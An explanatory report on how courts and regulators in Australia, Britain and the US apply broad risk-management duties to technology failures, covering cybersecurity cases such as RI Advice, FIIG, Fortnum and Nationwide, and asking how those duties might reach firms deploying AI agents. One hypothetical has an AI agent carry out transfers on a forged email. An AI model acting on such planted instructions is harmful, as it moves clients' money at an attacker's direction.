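# How courts and regulators apply general risk management duties to new technological failures, from cybersecurity to AI agents

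## What is a general duty, and how can it cover a technology nobody had in mind?

In business regulation, a general duty is an obligation that a legislature or regulator states in broad words, such as a duty to have adequate risk management systems, without listing the measures required. A specific rule requires a particular action, such as encrypting data or reporting a breach within a set time. Since about 2007, regulators in Britain, the United States and Australia have used general duties to punish firms for poor cybersecurity, although the provisions they relied on do not mention computers. Firms now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending messages or moving money, with little step-by-step human direction. Whether the same duties could make a firm liable for deploying an agent unsafely depends on how courts and regulators give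 specific meaning to broad words, sometimes decades after lawmakers wrote them.

Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* contains both general and specific obligations. Section 912A sets the general duties of firms that hold an Australian financial services (AFS) licence. Section 912DAA requires these firms to send the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a written report of certain events, including significant breaches of those duties, within 30 days of first knowing that there are reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. Comparing dates shows whether a report was late, but no similar check shows whether a firm's risk management was "adequate".

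### Three broad texts

Most of the law on this subject grows out of three provisions.

| | Australia | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 912A(1)(a) and (h), Corporations Act | Principle 3 of the Principles for Businesses | Section 5, Federal Trade Commission Act |
| Core demand | (a) "do all things necessary to ensure" that the firm provides its financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly"; (h) "have adequate risk management systems" | "take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively", and do so with "adequate risk management systems" | No "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" |
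| Who must comply | AFS licensees; (h) exempts most bodies that the prudential regulator, APRA, supervises | Firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises, and some payment and e-money firms | Most businesses, with exceptions that include banks and airlines |
| Enforcer | ASIC | FCA | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

The British wording comes from the FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, a list of twelve one-sentence obligations. The American wording is in section 45 of the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under a test Congress added in 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

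The Australian and British texts share a phrase about risk management systems but require different levels of effort. Principle 3 requires reasonable care. The FCA accepts in *PRIN 1.1 Application and purpose* that it must show fault, and that a firm does not break Principle 3 simply by failing to prevent unforeseeable risks. Paragraph (a) of the Australian section, read literally, is more demanding, since it requires "all things necessary". In its guide *AFS licensing* (2022), ASIC says that a licensee which breaks one of the other general duties has probably broken paragraph (a) too, and that a licensee can break (a) while complying with all the others.

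The American test differs from both because the FTC has to show harm, or at least the likelihood of it. The wording of section 912A(1)(h) and Principle 3 does not require that a customer lose money, so a regulator can act on weak systems alone.

### Why legislators write broadly, and what it costs

The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness explains that Congress wrote the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 in general terms because any complete list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes for easy evasion. Congress therefore left the Commission to identify unfair practices, subject to review by the courts. The FCA similarly describes its Principles as requirements "applicable in new or unforeseen situations" and warns firms not to treat its detailed rules as a complete statement of what the Principles require. A firm therefore cannot answer a charge under Principle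 3 merely by pointing out that no detailed rule mentions the technology that failed.

*Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) gives an example of how firms can evade a precise rule. Suppose a regulator wants brokers to treat customers fairly when they carry out orders. It could write a bright-line rule that brokers must execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule is easy to apply, but a broker can avoid it by bundling small orders together to get past the threshold, and some customers would do better if the broker spread their order over several days. The regulator could instead adopt a principle that brokers must pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. The principle is hard to evade and stays close to its purpose, but it is certain only to the extent that the regulator, firms and courts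 agree on what "fairly" means.

When that agreement is missing, firms find out late what the law required of them. Black and colleagues write that regulators may then judge conduct with hindsight, cautious firms may avoid harmless innovations, and regulators may hold a firm to its own ambitious internal policies even where the law requires less. They also distinguish certainty from predictability, because firms can live with some doubt about what a principle means if they know that the regulator will respect a reasonable attempt to follow it.

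Britain's experience gave the critics some support. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, had promoted principles heavily before the financial crisis. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that operating on principles alone was "illusory" and said the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", as reported in Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*. The Principles nonetheless stayed in force. In the United States, the GWU Competition Lab's *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (2024) argues that "unfair" has long been hard to define precisely, which leaves enforcers without a defined tool and businesses without clear standards. The 1994 test narrowed the word's meaning in consumer cases, but applying it still requires weighing injuries against benefits.

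The Australian delay is the most striking. The Corporations Act dates from 2001, yet the law firm Mallesons writes in *How the general "efficiently, honestly and fairly" obligation has adapted* (2026) that the important judicial development of that phrase happened in the last several years. One probable reason is that ASIC had little occasion to take the question to court. An article on the legal site Mondaq notes that breaches of section 912A became grounds for civil penalties only on 13 March 2019. Before then, ASIC could take administrative action, such as suspending a licence, but could not sue for a penalty over the breach itself.

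Regulators try to close the gap with guidance. ASIC calls the duties "principles-based" and concludes that it neither can nor should prescribe how to comply, but it spends some thirty pages on what it looks for. On risk management, it expects a structured process that identifies the risks facing the business, sets up controls against them and monitors whether the controls work. These systems have to adapt as the business and its risks change. ASIC points licensees to ISO 31000, a published standard on risk management, but says it checks firms against the law and their licence conditions, and against a standard only where one of those requires it. A published standard is therefore evidence of good practice, but following it does not guarantee compliance and departing from it is not automatically a breach.

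### The T.J. Hooper

Courts had to apply general words to new equipment long before computers. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a place of shelter, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off the New Jersey coast with its cargo of coal. The cargo owners sued the barge owner, and the barge owner sued the tugs. The case reached the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

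The dispute over the tugs was mainly about radio. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten each morning and evening. The morning forecast was only mildly worrying, but one northbound tow that received it, or a similar one, put in at the Breakwater, and three more followed. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong". The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither because their private receiving sets, which Hand described as partly a toy, were not working. The tug owner had neither supplied nor supervised the sets.

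The law required tugs to be seaworthy, meaning fit for the service they undertook. No statute required a receiver. One statute required some ships to carry a transmitter, but Hand set it aside because a transmitter is for calling for help, not getting news. The tug owner's better argument was that the trade had not generally adopted receivers, since only one line equipped its tugs with them. Hand accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but said custom could not settle the matter because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. A suitable set was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of such dangers in time. The court held the tugs unseaworthy.

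The court also held the barges unseaworthy, because their pumps had failed in weather they should have withstood. The tugs and barges were jointly liable to the cargo owners, and the barge owner could recover only half the value of its barges from the tugs.

The level of conduct against which a court measures what a firm did is the standard of care. Hand's route from the word "seaworthy" to a working radio has four steps, and later cases about quite different technologies repeat them:

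1. The risk has become part of the business.
2. The general duty covers that risk, whether or not its words mention the technology.
3. Experts or published practice supply the content of the duty, meaning what a careful firm would have done.
4. The firm fell short of that.

In *The T.J. Hooper* the first step needed little argument, because a March gale is not unusual on that coast and a tug towing half a mile of coal barges can barely manoeuvre. The danger was familiar, and the new technology was the remedy. When the technology itself creates the danger, a claimant or regulator has the harder task of showing that the danger was already a foreseeable part of running such a business. Under Britain's Principle 3 this can decide the case, given the FCA's concession about unforeseeable risks.

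The masters who took shelter made that choice at the time, with no lawsuit in view, and Hand remarked that courts seldom get such evidence from impartial experts. Their conduct also answered the objection that the court was judging in hindsight. Hand admitted that even the evening forecast hardly predicted a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour. He asked what a prudent master would have done on hearing it, and the master of the *Montrose* had testified that he would have put into port.

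Hand's famous sentence about a whole calling is broader than the case required. Some tugs had receivers and others did not, so there was no uniform practice to condemn. Hand acknowledged this, writing that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". Judges have sometimes gone further. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court found doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. A later court cited that case alongside Hand's opinion, according to Syfert's index of citations to *The T.J. Hooper*. A claimant has a much stronger case, though, if they can point to competitors already taking the precaution.

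### Who enforces, and who decides

*The T.J. Hooper* was a private lawsuit, so the claimants had to prove that the missing radio caused their loss. Regulators enforce the three modern texts, and each text has its own enforcement process.

ASIC can suspend or cancel a licence or add conditions to it. Since 2019 it has also been able to ask a court for a civil penalty. The maximum for a company can reach 10% of annual turnover, up to a cap, or three times the benefit gained, if that is more. The FCA can discipline a firm itself or go to court for an injunction or restitution, but private persons cannot claim damages for breach of a Principle. Under the American statute, the FTC can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order a company to stop. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

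Many cases are agreed, meaning that the defendant admits the breach or settles, so the court or regulator does not decide a disputed question. In a contested case, the defendant disputes the law or the facts and a judge rules on the dispute. Australia's best-known cybersecurity case, against the financial advice firm RI Advice, was agreed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills stresses that there was no contested hearing and that the court relied on an agreed statement of facts. The hotel company Wyndham contested the FTC's power to police data security, so judges had to rule on it.

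Other firms can learn from a settlement what a regulator wanted and what one defendant would accept, but neither side had to persuade a judge. Britain's regulator claimed that its settlements had value as precedents. Black and colleagues argue that a settlement is a compromise, and that it is hard to know how far its reading of a principle applies to other facts. American law treats settlements differently from orders won after a hearing. If the FTC wins such an order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice, although those companies can have the facts tried afresh. Since 1994 the statute has expressly excluded consent orders, which companies accept by agreement, from this power.

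### Deployers and developers of AI agents

An AI agent usually involves two companies, a developer that builds the underlying model and a deployer that uses the system in its business. Suppose a licensed investment adviser uses an agent to read clients' emails and carry out the transfers they ask for, and the agent obeys a forged email. The adviser is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer, though one company can be both.

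ASIC tells Australian licensees that they can outsource functions but not responsibility, and expects them to choose providers carefully and monitor their performance. A licensee that deploys an outside supplier's AI agent therefore remains responsible for the functions it performs. Other parts of section 912A are harder to apply to an AI agent. A licensee must train and supervise its representatives, but ASIC describes a representative as a person who acts on the licensee's behalf, and software is not a person. The duties to manage risk and to provide services efficiently, honestly and fairly, however, apply to the firm's whole operation, including work done by software.

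Section 912A and the British Principles do not cover a developer that holds no financial licence. The American ban on unfair practices does not depend on a licence, so it can apply to both the developer and the deployer.

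## How did an Australian licence duty come to require cybersecurity?

ASIC has taken three AFS licensees to court over poor cybersecurity, each time relying on the general duties in section 912A. RI Advice, a financial advice firm, admitted breaches in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022). FIIG Securities, which deals in bonds and similar investments, admitted breaches in the same court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026). Fortnum Private Wealth, another advice business, admitted breaches later in 2026. Because all three admitted breaches, no judge has had to choose between ASIC's account of adequate cybersecurity and a licensee's. The judges still gave reasons, though, and RI Advice continued to dispute the meaning of the law with ASIC after its admission.

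### Nine incidents at RI Advice

RI Advice authorised independently owned practices to give financial advice under its licence. From May 2018, there were between about 89 and 119 such practices at any one time, and they served at least 60,000 retail clients. The practices stored clients' personal details electronically, along with copies of passports and driver's licences.

The Federal Court of Australia set out nine cybersecurity incidents at the practices between June 2014 and May 2020. Most were ordinary frauds and break-ins. In 2014 an intruder used an adviser's email account to urge five clients to move money into a supposed investment, and one of them transferred about A$50,000. In 2016 a client received a forged request for money that appeared to come from a practice where everyone shared one password. In 2017 attackers broke into a server by trying passwords until one worked. They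 encrypted files on about 220 clients, and the practice never recovered them.

The worst incident began around 30 December 2017, when an intruder got into one practice's file server. The intruder stayed until mid-April 2018, with access to the personal information of several thousand people. Some of them later reported misuse, such as strangers opening bank accounts in their names. Over ten days in October 2017, outsiders had made 27,814 failed attempts to log in to the practice's system, using 2,178 usernames from ten countries. The practice's IT consultant found that 90% of the desktop computers there lacked up-to-date antivirus software and that passwords were kept in text files on the server.

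RI Advice's contracts with its practices set rules on antivirus software, passwords and backups, but until May 2018 it checked compliance only by asking advisers to confirm that they had read the rules. It learned of the long break-in on 15 May 2018 and started to make improvements. A consultancy called Security In Depth examined a sample of practices, found similar weaknesses across them and warned that, if the sample was typical, RI Advice urgently needed to make significant changes. RI Advice eventually settled on eleven recommended measures, but by the end of April 2020 only 34 of about 121 practices had confirmed that they followed them. Most practices did not have most of the measures working well until August 2021.

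ASIC sued in August 2020, alleging breaches of five paragraphs of section 912A(1) and seeking a financial penalty. One of those paragraphs requires "adequate risk management systems". In the final version of its claim, ASIC used more than 250 pages to apply this and the other duties to RI Advice's business. Shortly before the trial was due to start on 4 April 2022, the parties told Justice Rofe that they had settled. RI Advice admitted breaching paragraphs (a) and (h), and ASIC dropped the rest of its claim, including the penalty. On 5 May Justice Rofe declared the two breaches and ordered RI Advice to pay A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs and to hire Security In Depth to identify any further measures it needed.

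The declared breach runs from 15 May 2018 to 5 August 2021. RI Advice also admitted that its systems were inadequate before then, but the declaration covers only the years when it knew of the worst incident and was trying to improve its systems. It designed the improvements to meet its obligations as it understood them, but admitted that it took too long to put them in place. A licensee can therefore breach the duty while working in good faith on a remedy. RI Advice was also responsible for the security of computers that belonged to independently owned businesses.

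### What "efficiently, honestly and fairly" means

Judges had been interpreting these words from paragraph (a), and similar words in older laws, since at least 1988, and ASIC and RI Advice agreed on most of what those cases had decided.

Judges usually read "efficiently, honestly and fairly" as one combined standard, not three separate tests. In a 2020 case against AGM Markets, Justice Beach held that licensees must act "efficiently having regard to the dictates of honesty and fairness", and he read the other two words in the same way. Justice O'Bryan had questioned the combined reading in a 2019 appeal involving the bank Westpac, and Justice Rofe found no need to settle the matter in the RI Advice case. RI Advice wanted it clear that breaching a combined standard did not mean it had been dishonest, and the declaration against it mentions only a failure to provide services "efficiently and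 fairly". The declaration against FIIG uses all three words, although nobody suggested that FIIG had misbehaved deliberately.

"Efficiently" here means competently and has little to do with speed or cost. A 1988 decision in New South Wales described an efficient person as "capable, competent and adequate", and Justice Foster adopted that description in a 2012 case against Camelot Derivatives. He added that a licensee's work is inefficient if it falls below the reasonable standard that the public is entitled to expect. In the 2019 Westpac appeal, Chief Justice Allsop described fair conduct as free from bias, dishonesty or injustice and proper under the rules.

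The older ruling most useful for new technology came in 2018, in another Westpac case. Justice Beach held that a licensee can breach paragraph (a) without breaking any other law, because the paragraph itself creates the obligation. ASIC could therefore sue RI Advice without a cybersecurity statute, by arguing that running an advice business competently now includes protecting clients' data.

The courts have also read "all things necessary" less strictly than its wording suggests. By 2026 the Federal Court of Australia could cite its own decisions in cases against Commonwealth Bank and the pension fund AustralianSuper for the view that paragraph (a) does not require perfection. A judge looks at whether the licensee took steps in advance to comply, and does not infer a breach just because something went wrong. Justice Derrington, who decided the FIIG case, applied this to hacking. He observed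 that some hostile states fund attacks on Australian companies, that preventing every attack would be almost impossible, and that a successful attack does not by itself show a breach.

Judges have disagreed about how to read paragraph (a). Chief Justice Allsop described it as a way of making licensees adhere to "social and commercial norms", while Justice Beach preferred to treat it as a norm that the statute itself creates, to be read with the rest of the Act. RI Advice objected to the Chief Justice's wording, arguing that no social or commercial norm requires any particular system for managing cyber risk. Justice Rofe did not have to decide the point, since she did not understand ASIC to be accusing RI Advice of breaching such a norm. A firm that deploys AI agents could make the same objection with more force, because businesses have had much less time to form norms about them.

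### Who decides what is adequate

Justice Foster's remark about the public led to the only real dispute that Justice Rofe resolved. ASIC argued that a licensee is not efficient if its performance falls short of the reasonable standard the public is entitled to expect. RI Advice replied that this was the wrong test, at least for alleged inefficiency in risk management systems.

Justice Rofe agreed with RI Advice about how to find the content of the standard. She reasoned that managing cyber risk is highly technical, and only a person with the relevant skills can assess whether a firm's controls are good enough. The public may well expect a licensee to have adequate cybersecurity, but she held that this expectation "says nothing of the content", so it does not help a judge decide how often a firm should install software updates. She contrasted this with conduct that the public can judge for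 itself, such as charging fees for services that a firm never provided. In a technical field, the court asks what a reasonable person qualified in that field would do, and it will probably need expert evidence to find out.

A judge who applies this test cannot find against a firm simply because its customers were angry after a breach, or excuse weak controls because customers never thought to ask for better ones. The test is also easy to apply to AI agents, provided experts broadly agree on how to deploy them safely.

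Justice Rofe took the same approach to paragraph (h), which no judge appeared to have relevantly interpreted before. She held that "adequate" sets a standard for the court to apply, and that the court must start from the risks the particular business faces. She also held that qualified experts will probably inform the court's view, though the court makes the final decision. RI Advice operated through its authorised practices, so the relevant risks were those the practices faced.

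Justice Rofe reasoned much as Learned Hand did in moving from "seaworthy" to a working radio. Cyber risk had become a significant part of the business as financial services moved onto computers, so the duty to manage risk covered it. Experts establish what the duty requires, and RI Advice had fallen short. She added that a firm cannot eliminate cyber risk but can reduce it to an acceptable level with adequate documentation and controls.

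Justice Rofe's passage about cyber risk being a significant business risk that nobody can eliminate comes almost word for word from the statement of facts that ASIC and RI Advice had agreed, and no one had asked her to reject it. Her view that experts, not the public, set the standard carries more weight because the parties had argued opposite sides of that question. But the result did not depend on it, since RI Advice had already admitted the breaches. Both sides had also commissioned expert reports on what a firm like RI Advice should have done, but because they settled, no trial judge had to choose between the reports.

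The declarations did help ASIC in its later case against FIIG. In explaining why she made them, Justice Rofe wrote that they may clarify to licensees that section 912A applies to cybersecurity. The parties in the FIIG case cited her finding against RI Advice as authority that inadequate cybersecurity can breach paragraph (a), and Justice Derrington accepted their account of the law. Justice Rofe's finding, which RI Advice had agreed to, thus became part of the legal basis for a finding that FIIG also agreed to.

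### FIIG Securities

FIIG looked after between A$2.99 billion and A$3.7 billion of clients' assets. From 19 May 2023, attackers downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data from its servers, including clients' driver's licences, passport information, bank details and tax file numbers. Screenshots of two documents later appeared on the dark web. FIIG told some 18,000 clients that their information might be at risk, according to ASIC (2026).

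FIIG knew about the risk of an attack throughout the period ASIC complained of, from 13 March 2019 to 8 June 2023. It had firewalls, detection software, written policies and between 9 and 14 IT staff. The parties explained in a statement of agreed facts why these were not enough, and the Federal Court of Australia reproduced the shortcomings over 22 paragraphs.

| Area | What FIIG did | What the agreed facts treat as adequate |
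|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Had no plan of the required kind until about January 2023 | A plan for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack, with a test at least once a year |
| Powerful accounts | Kept passwords in files on its network and used the accounts for ordinary work as well | Separate accounts, secure storage and passwords of at least 14 characters |
| Access rights | Did not review them every quarter | A quarterly review |
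| Finding weaknesses | Never scanned its network for known flaws, and hired testers to try to break in only around February 2023 | Scans with follow-up, and break-in tests at least once a year |
| Firewalls | Let internal systems connect to the internet more freely than their work required | Only the access each system needs |
| Software updates | Had no update plan and left two notorious flaws, EternalBlue and BlueKeep, unrepaired for years | Repairs within 30 days for serious flaws, 90 days for medium ones and 12 months for the rest |
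| Detection software | Installed it on some machines, ran versions that were well out of date and did not check alerts daily | Current versions, daily updates, and daily checks by someone with the right skills |
| Remote access | Had no multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, from late 2022 | Multi-factor authentication |
| Training | Told new staff about its policies and sent two emails about phishing in 2022 | Mandatory training every year |
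| Review | Had no process for checking whether its controls worked | Quarterly checks of the detection software and yearly checks of everything else |

The right-hand column reads like a set of specific rules, but section 912A contains none of them. ASIC and FIIG agreed on the figures. Justice Derrington remarked only that the appropriate level of security could be inferred from the list of failures, and no expert had to justify 14 characters rather than 12, or 30 days rather than 45. JD Supra's *First ASIC Penalty For Cybersecurity Failures* treats the agreement on what was adequate as a central feature of the case, but notes that adequacy depends on context.

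That context has five parts. The parties agreed, and Justice Derrington accepted, that the standard of competence for FIIG depended on:

- the nature of its business, including its size and resources
- the personal information it held
- the value of the assets it held and advised on
- the size of the cyber risks and what could follow from them
- its contractual obligations to clients

A small advice firm that holds little data could therefore argue for a shorter list than FIIG's, and a large bank should expect a longer one. The parties again described the standard as what the public is entitled to expect, citing the part of the RI Advice judgment where Justice Rofe warned against using public expectation to fill in technical content. The two descriptions are compatible if the public is entitled to expect whatever a qualified expert would consider reasonable, but neither FIIG nor ASIC asked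 the court to say so.

FIIG admitted three breaches. It breached paragraph (a) because it lacked adequate security measures, resources and risk management systems. It breached paragraph (d), which requires adequate financial, technological and human resources, because it spent too little on security and had nobody with enough time and expertise for it. The Chief Operating Officer had operational responsibility for IT security, and the IT staff had other duties and lacked the specialist skills. The grounds for the breach of paragraph (h), which covers risk management systems, were narrower.

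### Firms that promise little

Both parties accepted that FIIG had fallen short of paragraph (h) by not putting adequate security measures in place and by not fully applying the controls in its own policies. They agreed that the declaration should cover only the failure to apply those controls, and Justice Derrington made it in that form.

Read alone, the declaration looks like a penalty for writing good policies, because a firm with empty policies would have had no controls to neglect. Black and colleagues warned of this kind of outcome in 2007.

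The rest of the judgment resolves most of this concern. Justice Derrington wrote that paragraph (h) required FIIG to identify and evaluate its cyber risks, set up and maintain adequate controls, and monitor whether the controls worked. A firm that had written nothing down would fail at the first step. A thin policy would not help under paragraphs (a) and (d) either, because those declarations rest on the measures FIIG should have had, whether or not it had promised them. The parties probably left the missing measures out of the declaration under (h) to avoid counting the same failure twice. Justice Derrington later described FIIG's neglect of its own controls as a factually distinct form of conduct, which fits that explanation.

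Similarly, Justice Rofe's finding against RI Advice did not depend on what the company's own standards contained. She found that it had breached paragraph (h) by failing to implement adequate measures and exposing clients to an unacceptable level of risk.

Firms that promise little still have some advantage. FIIG's custody terms assured clients that it had "computer systems which are secure", and its contractual obligations were one of the five things that set the standard it had to meet. If two firms were otherwise identical, the one whose terms promised more could face a higher standard. It is also easier for ASIC to prove that a firm ignored its own manual than to prove, through experts, what the manual should have contained. The law is no more lenient towards a firm with no policy on AI agents, but ASIC would have a harder case to prepare against it than against a firm that wrote a detailed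 policy and did not follow it.

### From A$41.25 million to A$2.5 million

FIIG's case was the first in which the Federal Court imposed civil penalties for cybersecurity failures under the general licence duties, as ASIC announced on the day of the orders. The calculation starts with the penalty unit, an amount in Australian law that the government raises from time to time. The parties agreed that the maximum for each breach was 50,000 units. A unit was worth A$210 when the breaches began in March 2019, A$222 from July 2020 and A$275 from January 2023. FIIG's breaches lasted into the final period, and the parties used the highest value:

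50,000 units × A$275 = A$13.75 million for each breach

3 breaches × A$13.75 million = A$41.25 million

FIIG was too small for the alternative maximum penalty of 10% of turnover to matter. The eventual penalty of A$2.5 million was about 8% of its 2025 turnover, which implies turnover of roughly A$31 million and an alternative maximum of roughly A$3 million.

The Federal Court of Australia then had to find an appropriate penalty below the maximum. Judges do this without a formula, weighing all the relevant factors together with deterrence as the main aim. The case law calls this "instinctive synthesis". In this case the parties proposed A$2.5 million, and Justice Derrington had to decide whether that was appropriate. Under a 2015 High Court decision, a judge who is satisfied that the agreed facts are accurate and the proposed penalty is appropriate should normally accept the proposal.

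Justice Derrington gave several reasons for setting the penalty at about 6% of the A$41.25 million maximum, which was more than three times FIIG's net assets. The three breaches overlapped, since all of them stemmed at least partly from the same missing measures, and the law avoids punishing a company twice for the same conduct. FIIG had not acted deliberately and had no record of similar breaches. It had cooperated early, and the parties had agreed on a substantial discount for that. The known financial losses had also fallen mainly on FIIG, which spent about A$1.5 million on cleaning up. He accepted that the theft might cause clients significant harm, but nobody could quantify it.

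On the other side, he noted that adequate cybersecurity would have cost FIIG about A$1.2 million over the whole period, so the penalty was roughly double what it had saved. A firm that weighed only the penalty against the savings would still expect to save money by underspending if it put the chance of a penalty below about 48%. Including the A$500,000 that FIIG paid towards ASIC's costs and the A$1.5 million clean-up lowers that threshold to about 27%.

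The court also considered whether FIIG's failures caused the theft. The parties agreed only that if FIIG had had adequate measures in place on 19 May 2023 and had followed its own risk management procedures, there was an "increased chance" that it could have detected the attack and responded sooner, and prevented some or all of the data from leaving. The agreed facts date many of the failures, such as the unrepaired EternalBlue flaw, only up to "at least" February 2023, three months before the attack, so they do not establish which of these weaknesses remained when the attackers arrived.

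*Cybersecurity enforcement intensifies*, by the law firm Corrs, links FIIG's failures to the theft more firmly than ASIC does. It reports that FIIG admitted adequate measures "would have" enabled earlier detection and prevented some or all of the theft. ASIC also uses "would have" for earlier detection, but is more cautious about whether FIIG could have stopped the download. The difference matters less for ASIC than for clients, because a breach of section 912A does not depend on harm, so causation affected only the size of the penalty. A client who sued FIIG for damages would ordinarily have to show that the failures probably caused a loss, and an increased chance of catching the attackers might not be enough.

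The period of the breaches starts on 13 March 2019 because civil penalties became available that day, through a new subsection, 912A(5A). FIIG's security was already inadequate by then. The company had still not installed the patch that Microsoft released for the EternalBlue flaw in March 2017. Conduct before 13 March 2019 could still support a declaration, as it did in RI Advice's case.

The date of the change in the law may also help explain why RI Advice paid no penalty, since ten months of the conduct it admitted came before 13 March 2019. But more than two years came after, and ASIC had originally asked for a penalty, so the change cannot be the whole explanation. Justice Rofe did not discuss why the parties had left the penalty out. They settled just before a long trial, so ASIC may have given it up in exchange for the admissions.

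### Fortnum Private Wealth

ASIC filed its case against Fortnum in the Supreme Court of New South Wales on 21 July 2025. Like RI Advice, Fortnum held a licence under which many separate practices gave advice, and ASIC accused it of failing to manage cyber risks across that network. ASIC alleged breaches of paragraphs (a), (d) and (h), as in FIIG's case, and also of paragraph (f), which requires a licensee to make sure its representatives are adequately trained and competent.

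The case was directly relevant to firms whose policies promise little, because ASIC challenged the content of Fortnum's policy as well as Fortnum's failure to enforce it. ASIC's *Originating Process and Concise Statement* (2025) describes a cybersecurity policy that Fortnum issued in April 2021. The policy asked each practice to answer a questionnaire with "yes", "no" or "unsure", discuss any weak answers with Fortnum or an IT consultant, and sign a form confirming its security measures. ASIC alleged that the policy did not require practices to fix the weaknesses they reported, and that Fortnum had no way of checking whether the consultants were competent. The policy also left the government's main recommended protections, known as the Essential Eight, in an optional advanced section.

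According to ASIC, enforcement was worse. By the 1 September 2021 deadline, about 44% of practices had completed the questionnaire and about 11% had signed the form. In mid-2022 Fortnum decided that the policy was too weak and began to write a new one. It stopped requiring the questionnaire and the form, and did not replace them until it introduced the new policy in May 2023. In September 2022, attackers stole more than 200 gigabytes of data on up to 9,828 clients from one of the practices and published it. ASIC also alleged that Fortnum employed nobody with cybersecurity expertise and had not hired a specialist consultant when it wrote the 2021 policy.

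At first the case looked as though it might produce a contested ruling. The court set timetables for evidence in November and December 2025, according to the editor's notes on ASIC (2025), the regulator's announcement of the case. It heard the matter on 2 October 2026, and Justice Black gave judgment on 12 October. By then Fortnum had admitted that it failed to manage cybersecurity risk adequately. Justice Black ordered it to pay the proposed A$1.35 million penalty and A$250,000 towards ASIC's costs, as Brearley (2026) reported in *Fortnum Private Wealth handed AU$1.35m fine for cybersecurity failures*. He was satisfied that the penalty carried the "necessary sting or burden" for a business of Fortnum's size, and took into account that the breaches were not deliberate and that Fortnum had cooperated.

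In each of ASIC's three court cases, therefore, the licensee made admissions. A court deciding a contested case would probably still find that section 912A covers cybersecurity. "Risk management systems" naturally includes managing a risk that every financial firm faces, and none of the three firms argued otherwise. How much the duty requires is unsettled, because the cases relied on the parties' agreement on that point.

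In a contested case, experts for each side would have to defend their lists of measures under cross-examination, and the judge would have to explain why one measure was necessary and another only desirable. The judge might also have to decide how much cost matters. In FIIG's case, the A$1.2 million cost of compliance came up only in setting the penalty, and nobody had to ask whether each measure was worth what it cost. A firm in Fortnum's position could argue that a basic policy was reasonable when it was written in 2021, and the court would have to separate what specialists recommended then from what seemed obvious after the theft. The firm could also dispute how closely a licensee must supervise the computers of businesses it does not own.

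Such a ruling could also be appealed. A Full Federal Court decision would bind single judges of that court, and it could settle whether the standard in paragraph (a) comes from social norms, the statute or experts. But ASIC would be taking a risk, because a court that heard both sides might decide that the duty requires less than FIIG agreed to.

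## How have British regulators used broad principles against technology failures?

British regulators have fined firms for technology failures under the Principles for Businesses since at least 2007, twelve years before ASIC could seek penalties for breaches of section 912A. The firms in the main cases settled with the regulator, so no judge decided them. The most important contested ruling on the Principles concerned insurance sales.

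### Final notices and judgments

Four of the Principles appear in the technology cases. Principle 2 requires a firm to run its business with "due skill, care and diligence", Principle 3 covers organisation and risk management, Principle 6 covers treating customers fairly, and Principle 7 covers communicating clearly and without misleading. The kind of fault the regulator must show varies between them. Roughly, Principle 2 suits a piece of work done badly and Principle 3 suits weak organisation and controls, although one failure can breach both.

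When the regulator decides to fine a firm, it issues a decision notice. The firm can then take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, an independent body of judges and expert members. If the firm does not, the regulator issues a final notice setting out the facts, the breach and the penalty. A firm that settles early receives a 30% discount. The FSA issued its *Final Notice* (2007) to the lender Nationwide only five days after the decision notice, once Nationwide had confirmed that it would not go to the tribunal. The two sides had agreed the facts, and the FSA's own settlement decision makers approved the outcome.

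A final notice contains only the regulator's reasoning, on facts the firm has agreed. No court has to follow it, whereas a judge's reasoning in a contested case can bind later courts. It is also a weaker precedent than Australia's agreed cases, where a judge at least had to be satisfied that the penalty was appropriate. Other firms still study final notices to learn what the regulator expects.

| Firm and year | What happened | Principles | Fine | Before the 30% settlement discount |
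|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide, 2007 | A thief stole a laptop holding customer data | 3 | £980,000 | £1.4 million |
| Tesco Bank, 2018 | Criminals generated working debit card numbers | 2 | £16.4 million | £33,562,400, which is also before a 30% credit for mitigation |
| TSB, 2022 | A move to a new computer platform disrupted banking services | 2 and 3 | £29.75 million | £42.5 million |
| Equifax Ltd, 2023 | Hackers took British data from its US parent's servers | 3, 6 and 7 | £11,164,400 | £15,949,200 |

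### Warnings that the firms already had

In August 2006 a thief took a laptop from the home of a Nationwide employee. Nationwide was Britain's largest building society, a lender owned by its members, and had more than 11 million customers. The laptop held confidential customer information. The employee reported the theft promptly but did not say what was on the machine, and Nationwide did not try to find out during the three weeks the employee was then abroad on holiday.

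The FSA relied on Principle 3 alone and did not specify a breach of any detailed rule, which the law firm Osborne Clarke found notable. The firm also pointed out that the penalty covered a period starting in December 2004, long before the theft. The FSA accepted that no security could rule out the loss of a laptop, but it faulted Nationwide for not controlling what staff copied onto portable devices, so that a single theft could expose a large amount of customer data.

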